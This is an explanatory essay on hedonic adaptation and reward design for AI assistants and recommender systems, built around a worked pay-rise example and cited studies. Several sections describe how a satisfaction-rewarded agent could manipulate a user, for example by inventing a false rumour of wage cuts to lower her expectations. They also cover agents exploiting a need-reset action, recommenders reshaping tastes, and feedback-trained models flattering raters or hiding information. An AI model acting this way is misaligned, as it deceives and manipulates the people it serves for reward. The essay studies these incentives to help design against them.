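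Only the functions with a tracked standard count her feelings correctly over both horizons. No single fixed value can do so, because the rise is worth an average of 5.1 per period over five periods but only 2.5 over thirty. When the length of a decision is known, though, a fixed value set to the average over that length works well. Zhang describes a similar shortcut at Spotify, where one model predicts whether a listener will briefly try a show and another predicts how strong a habit will follow.

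The tracked standard is much harder to learn. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a forum post, explains that if feelings adjust to circumstances, a reward function can't depend on present circumstances alone. It must also depend on the person's internal state or her whole history, and either makes the learning problem far larger.

### A low reading doesn't mean a cheap loss

An assistant that has to cut a family's spending might ask them how much satisfaction they get from each thing they pay for. Hot water could score close to zero because the family hasn't thought about it for years. If the assistant treats that score as the value of hot water, it will cancel the boiler repair.

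The employee's salary is a similar case. Once she has adapted, the rise gives her a satisfaction of 2, so an agent that stores 2 as its value would swap it for the free afternoon, which gives her 3. But her reference level is still 10, so losing the rise would take her from 2 to −8. With the afternoon added, she would feel −5, then −1, 1, 2 and 2.5, compared with 2 throughout if she had kept the rise.

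We can see where the mistake comes from by rearranging the formula for experienced utility:

h = x − (1 − w)·r

Her circumstances x count in full, however used to them she is. Adaptation lowers her satisfaction h by raising r, but reducing x by 10 still reduces h by 10. The reading of 2 is her level of satisfaction with the rise, so finding how much she would lose without it means subtracting her level of satisfaction without the rise.

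The error is proportionally largest over short spans, because she adapts to the loss as well. In the first period, the loss is 2 according to the stored value but is really 10. Over five periods the figures are 10 and 25.5, and over thirty they are 60 and 76.

An agent can avoid the trap by asking her how she would feel without the rise instead of how she feels with it. Her answer may be too gloomy, since people tend to overestimate how long a loss will hurt. But that error would only make the agent too reluctant to take things away, which is safer than being too willing.

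### What pays when satisfaction is a gap

An agent with a tracked standard can predict the −8, so it won't make this mistake. But it can also plan ways of changing what she is used to. To see which plans would pay, take the full treadmill, with w = 0 and h = x − r. In each period the reference level rises by a·(x − r), so

x − r = (new r − old r)/a

Her satisfaction in any period is the rise in her reference level divided by a. When we add up the periods, each new r is the next period's old r, so everything in between cancels:

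total satisfaction = (final r − starting r)/a

The pay rise takes r from 0 to 10. With a = 0.5, it brings 20 units in total, the sum of 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on.

Taking the rise away and giving it back therefore produces no net satisfaction. If an adapted employee loses it for one period, she feels −10. When it returns, she feels 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which adds up to 10. The total is zero because her reference level starts and ends at 10. An agent that collected ratings only after the rise came back would record the pleasure but not the pain. In practice the cycle would probably do harm. If losses feel twice as strong as gains, her total is −10, and with w = 0.2 she also loses the lasting 2 for the period without the rise.

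If the agent can change only her circumstances, it can't raise her total satisfaction without leaving her with a higher reference level. To keep her satisfaction at 2, it has to raise her salary by 1 every period. Spreading a rise of 10 over ten steps still gives a total of 20.

If the agent can change her expectations directly, it has a cheaper option. Suppose it persuades her to expect less, so that r falls while her salary stays the same. She then enjoys getting used to her own salary again, and the sum becomes

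total satisfaction = (final r − starting r + all direct reductions in r)/a

Each unit by which the agent lowers her expectations adds 2 units of satisfaction. If it lowers them by 1 in every period, she can feel a steady 2 on a frozen salary, the same as someone who gets a rise in every period. The agent might do this by reminding her truthfully that many people earn less or by inventing a rumour that her company is about to cut wages, and the reward would be the same. Slowing her adaptation after a gain would also increase the reward, and many people might agree to it. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* suggests that a lot of people would remove the controls that make pleasure fade if they could.

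Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested something close to this with artificial agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. The agents got one reward for reaching the goal and another for relieving three built-in needs, which grew over time. The relief reward at each step equalled the fall in a measure of total need, so the sum cancelled as it does above, and an agent could never collect more relief reward than the measure's starting value of 0.75. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs to zero.

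Agents with the reset action learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The reward still favoured solving the task, because in every layout Metoyer checked, the best route to the goal scored more than any way of failing, even with resets. But the agents got stuck before discovering this. In one set of runs, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each reset was enough for the agents to learn the task every time.

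The employee's assistant has a stronger incentive to reset than Metoyer's agents did. Those agents lost reward as their needs grew back, so resetting could gain them at most 0.75 overall. The employee enjoys herself while her expectations grow back, so the assistant keeps gaining reward, with no cap on the total.

A designer could penalize the assistant for influencing her expectations, as Metoyer penalized resets. The designer could instead calculate r from her salary history with the adaptation rule and ignore any other change in r. The assistant would then earn no reward for talking her into lower expectations, but it would also earn none for helping her appreciate what she has. Neither fix removes the incentive to escalate.

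### What discounting changes

Without discounting, the total depends only on where the reference level starts and ends. With discounting, the timing matters too. If each period counts for γ times as much as the one before, the same rearrangement gives

discounted total = (weighted average of future r − starting r)/a

where the weights are (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on. With γ = 0.9, a rise of 10 all at once is worth 18.2, while ten yearly steps of 1 are worth only 11.8. An impatient agent therefore gives everything as early as possible and leaves her nothing to look forward to.

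Cycles no longer sum to zero either. Taking the rise away and then giving it back now loses 1.8 because the pain comes first, while giving her a rise for one period and then withdrawing it gains 1.8 because the pleasure comes first. An agent would rather make the rise permanent, but if it can't, it will give temporary benefits, as a free trial does.

Discounting can also be useful. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews a theory in which an animal's reward is the reduction in its distance from a healthy state. Without discounting, the total reward for getting from hungry to full is the same however long it takes. With discounting, maximising reward is equivalent to minimising the discounted total of those distances, so the animal has a reason to eat soon.

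### Satisfaction as a signal

Programmers often give a learning agent extra rewards for progress, to help it find a distant goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an extra reward can't alter which behaviour is best if it is the change in some function of the agent's situation, but that other kinds of extra reward can.

In the pay-rise model, the fading part of satisfaction is a change of this kind. It equals (1 − w)/a times the change in the reference level, so for the pay rise it can never add up to more than 16. The lasting part adds 2 in every period without limit. Over a long enough life, the lasting part decides which option is best, and the fading part affects only how quickly a learner finds out. (With discounting this is no longer exact, because the proof requires the later value to count for less, and satisfaction in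 the model doesn't follow that rule.)

This fits the idea that feelings fade because they help us learn, which simulations by Dubey and colleagues partly support. But the fading pleasure still has value, and its 16 units determine the employee's choice over any horizon shorter than 16 periods. Removing it also leaves the lasting value of the rise unknown. The agent picks the free afternoon if that value is 2 per period, but picks the rise if it is 10 because of everything the money can buy.

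Treating satisfaction as a signal is most useful for detecting problems. The model predicts that the employee will rate the rise at 6 after one period. If she does, the learner has no reason to change its estimate of what the rise is worth. If she rates it at 1, something else may have happened, such as longer hours. A learner that reacts to the gap between the predicted and actual ratings won't mistake ordinary adaptation for disappointment.

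A measure based on surprise can still give an assistant a reason to mislead the person it looks after. Gershman's measure is the true value of a goal minus its estimated value, and he argues that an agent can't easily cheat it by deceiving itself. If the agent made everything rewarding, it would come to expect the rewards and nothing would surprise it. But an assistant looking after someone else could raise the measure by making her underestimate the value of her goals.

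### Adaptation in recommender systems

Recommender systems face a version of this problem because people tire of songs and videos. Curmei and colleagues built mathematical models of three psychological effects for these systems, including hedonic adaptation. They represent a user's tastes as a point in a space of possible tastes. Hedonic adaptation moves this point a fixed share of the way back to the user's usual tastes after each recommendation, whatever was recommended.

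In the pay-rise model, the employee's reference level follows her circumstances, so giving her more changes what she is used to. In the model of Curmei and colleagues, the baseline never moves, so the system has nothing to gain from escalation. Their model also misses much of what happened in the experiments they cite. It predicts that someone who starts with her usual tastes and hears the same song every day would give it the same average rating forever.

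Curmei and colleagues' most useful result for a designer concerns mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. If a user's tastes are fixed, one standard selection rule gives the best possible trade-off between high ratings and variety. They changed the rule so that it recommended only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. The new rule did worse for users with fixed tastes. For users whose tastes shifted with exposure, it scored higher than the standard rule on both measures, because it was changing their tastes. A company that looked only at ratings and variety would conclude that the manipulative system was better. These results come from simulations, and Curmei and colleagues did not test the models on data from a real service.

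Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, had earlier modelled satiation as a hidden state that builds up each time a person consumes something and wears off during a break. Suppose a song is worth 10 when fresh, each play adds 1 unit of satiation, half of the satiation wears off before the next play, and each remaining unit lowers the song's value by 4. With repeated plays, the song's value falls from 10 to 8, 7, 6.5 and so on, towards 6. After a long enough break, it returns to nearly 10. Liu and colleagues proved that if these numbers are the same for every song, the best policy is to play the songs in rotation.

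Rotation would be a bad way to pay someone, because an employee who has got used to a rise suffers while it is gone. If her employer paid the rise only in alternate periods, her long-run average satisfaction would be 1 instead of 2. A learner that mistakes adaptation for satiation would take things away so that they feel fresh when they return.

Satiation and adaptation also have to be learned in different ways. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues plays each item repeatedly, estimates how quickly satiation builds up and wears off, and then plans. Testing an employee's adaptation to her salary this way would mean withdrawing it to see how much that hurt, so a learner has to rely instead on changes that happen anyway and on what people say.

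Later work confirms that it matters whether tastes can change. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) finds that the best recommendations differ drastically depending on whether a user's tastes are fixed or shift. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses where a user's tastes and the system's estimates of them settle when each affects the other. A designer cannot determine from either result which changes in taste are acceptable.

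### Whose evaluation counts?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends a standard model of sequential decisions so that the person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. If someone would score the same event differently before and after a change, a designer has to decide which score to use.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, leaving him alone totals 20 over two steps, while showing him conspiracy theories totals 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so the system does better by converting him. A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it doesn't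 work in every case. A system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because the user loses trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table below applies six of them to the employee, with her reference level as what changes. The last column shows the most each objective could gain over 30 periods by lowering her expectations once by 1 unit.

| Whose standards score each period | Agent picks | Gain from lowering r by 1 |
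|---|---|---|
| Hers before the choice | The rise | 0 |
| Hers at that moment | The afternoon | 1.6 |
| Hers at the end | The afternoon | 24 |
| Hers at that moment, looking one period ahead | The rise | 0.8 |
| Hers at that moment, but the agent may not affect her standards | The afternoon | Forbidden |
| All the standards she could have, and each must prefer the plan to doing nothing | The rise | 0 |

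Of the other two objectives, one uses the standards she would have had without the AI, and the other uses the standards of whichever of her selves the designer trusts most. In this example, an AI following either objective would choose the rise.

Judging every period by her final standards invites the most manipulation, because an agent can raise the score for all 30 periods by persuading her to expect less just before the end. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, since people judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore earn better ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

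Using her initial standards gives the agent no reason to lower her expectations, but it can keep her in a situation she has come to dislike. Suppose the better-paid job also exhausts her, which lowers her satisfaction by 5 in every period. By her initial standards, the job is worth 10 − 5 = 5 in every period, so the agent keeps her in it indefinitely. But her actual satisfaction is 5, then 1, then −1, and eventually −3. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one.

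A strict ban on influencing her standards fails for a different reason. The pay rise itself raises her reference level, so the ban would prevent the agent from giving it to her. It would also forbid every other improvement that people get used to.

Adaptation also differs from Bob's case because the employee's reference level moves all her scores up or down together, so it never changes which option she prefers. The rise scores 10 and the afternoon 3 by her old standards, and they score 2 and −5 by her adapted standards. Whatever her reference level, she prefers the rise by 7 per period, yet over 30 periods she would feel better with the afternoon. Carroll and colleagues note that adding up scores moment by moment can conflict with a choice that all of a person's selves agree on.

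Someone who cares only about feelings would say that the selves are wrong, because nobody will feel 10 in the twentieth year. A desire theorist would reply that the afternoon comes out ahead only because it keeps her standards low. The formal model can't settle this disagreement. Carroll and colleagues point out that tracking the reference level doesn't settle it either, because the designer still has to decide whether to judge each moment by the person's standards at that moment.

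We also can't tell from the numbers whether an influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. Similarly, a reminder to be grateful and a false rumour about wage cuts can lower the employee's expectations by the same amount.

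### Adding what she values beyond the feeling

A reward function with a separate term for endorsed value can represent the employee who wants to support her parents. Let v be what the rise is worth to her per period beyond how it feels.

Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to v being 0 and v being 2. Over 30 periods, the rise is worse than the afternoon by 14 if v is 0 and better by 46 if v is 2. The rise is better by 16 on average, so a learner that has to guess should choose it. If the learner could find out v first, it would choose the afternoon when v is 0 and the rise when v is 2, for an average gain of 23 over always choosing the afternoon. Asking her is therefore worth up to 7 units. That benefit disappears if the designer replaces the uncertainty with a single value of v treated as certain.

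Asking the employee, or collecting more data about her, can't remove all of the uncertainty about the weight on v, because that weight is partly a moral judgement about what makes a life go well. She can say how much she cares about supporting her parents, but a hedonist would still give that no weight beyond the feelings it causes.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a formula like this can work in general. They argue that learned reward functions suit only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to measure their values on one scale. The employee may have no common scale for her own satisfaction and her parents' security. For a general assistant, Tan and colleagues would replace the person's preferences with standards for a good assistant, which the people affected should agree on.

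Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also reject fixed preferences as the target, because people form their preferences partly by interacting with technology. They would still have an AI improve people's estimated well-being, but only within limits on how it may change those people. One limit concerns conflict between a person's goals and her deeper commitments, as when someone works more to support a family and then has no time for them. Another requires that she would not reject the whole course of events in hindsight.

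The second requirement would catch the exhausting job, provided she still remembers what she gave up. On its own, it has the same weakness as judging by her final standards, because an agent could shape her views before she looks back. Kanwal and Tran therefore want separate limits on manipulation. They sketch an approach but don't present a working system, and how to measure these things remains open. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, which matters for pay because one employee's rise can change what her colleagues expect.

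### Follow her choice, correct it or inform her?

Suppose the employee asks her assistant to get her the pay rise, and the assistant suspects she has forgotten about adaptation. It could do as she says, steer her towards the free afternoon, or tell her what it knows and let her decide.

With the same even odds as before, if the assistant does as she says, the loss is 14 if she has made a mistake and nothing if she is supporting her parents, so the expected loss is 7. If it steers her towards the afternoon, the loss is 46 if she is supporting her parents, so the expected loss is 23. The assistant would have to be at least 77% sure she had made a mistake for steering her to be the better choice, even if her autonomy had no value in itself.

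The assistant would also need to know how much of her satisfaction will last. The afternoon beats the rise in the long run only because w, the lasting share, is 0.2. If w were 0.3, the rise would settle at 3 and never feel worse than the afternoon. No study of wages has measured the lasting share precisely enough to tell 0.2 from 0.3, so an assistant that overrode her choice would be relying on a guess.

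Informing her avoids most of these problems. If she has made a mistake and believes the assistant, she can correct it. If she wants the money for her parents, she can ignore the warning. The assistant doesn't have to work out which is true, although asking would help. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports a study in which people's choices about who should receive a kidney shifted over several days, and the choices alone couldn't show why. It recommends collecting people's reasons as well.

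The adaptation exercise suggests that telling her may not change her choice, though the exercise's effect on the pursuit of gains is unknown. An assistant could ask her for a new forecast to check that she has absorbed the information.

An assistant's forecasts can also influence people. If it earns reward from a user's later satisfaction, it has an incentive to exaggerate how quickly the pleasure will fade, since someone who expects little is easier to please. Its developers should score the accuracy of its forecasts against how people later feel, and keep that score separate from how satisfied its users are. The assistant should also give a range. "Many people lose much of the extra satisfaction within a few years, but some keep a good part of it" is much closer to the evidence than a single number.

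An assistant can't discuss adaptation before every song or purchase. For small choices that are easy to reverse, following the person's request does little harm even when she is wrong. Taking away something she already has is different, because her low satisfaction with it is a poor measure of how much worse off she would be without it. The assistant should ask her before cancelling anything she has had for years, even if she never mentions it.
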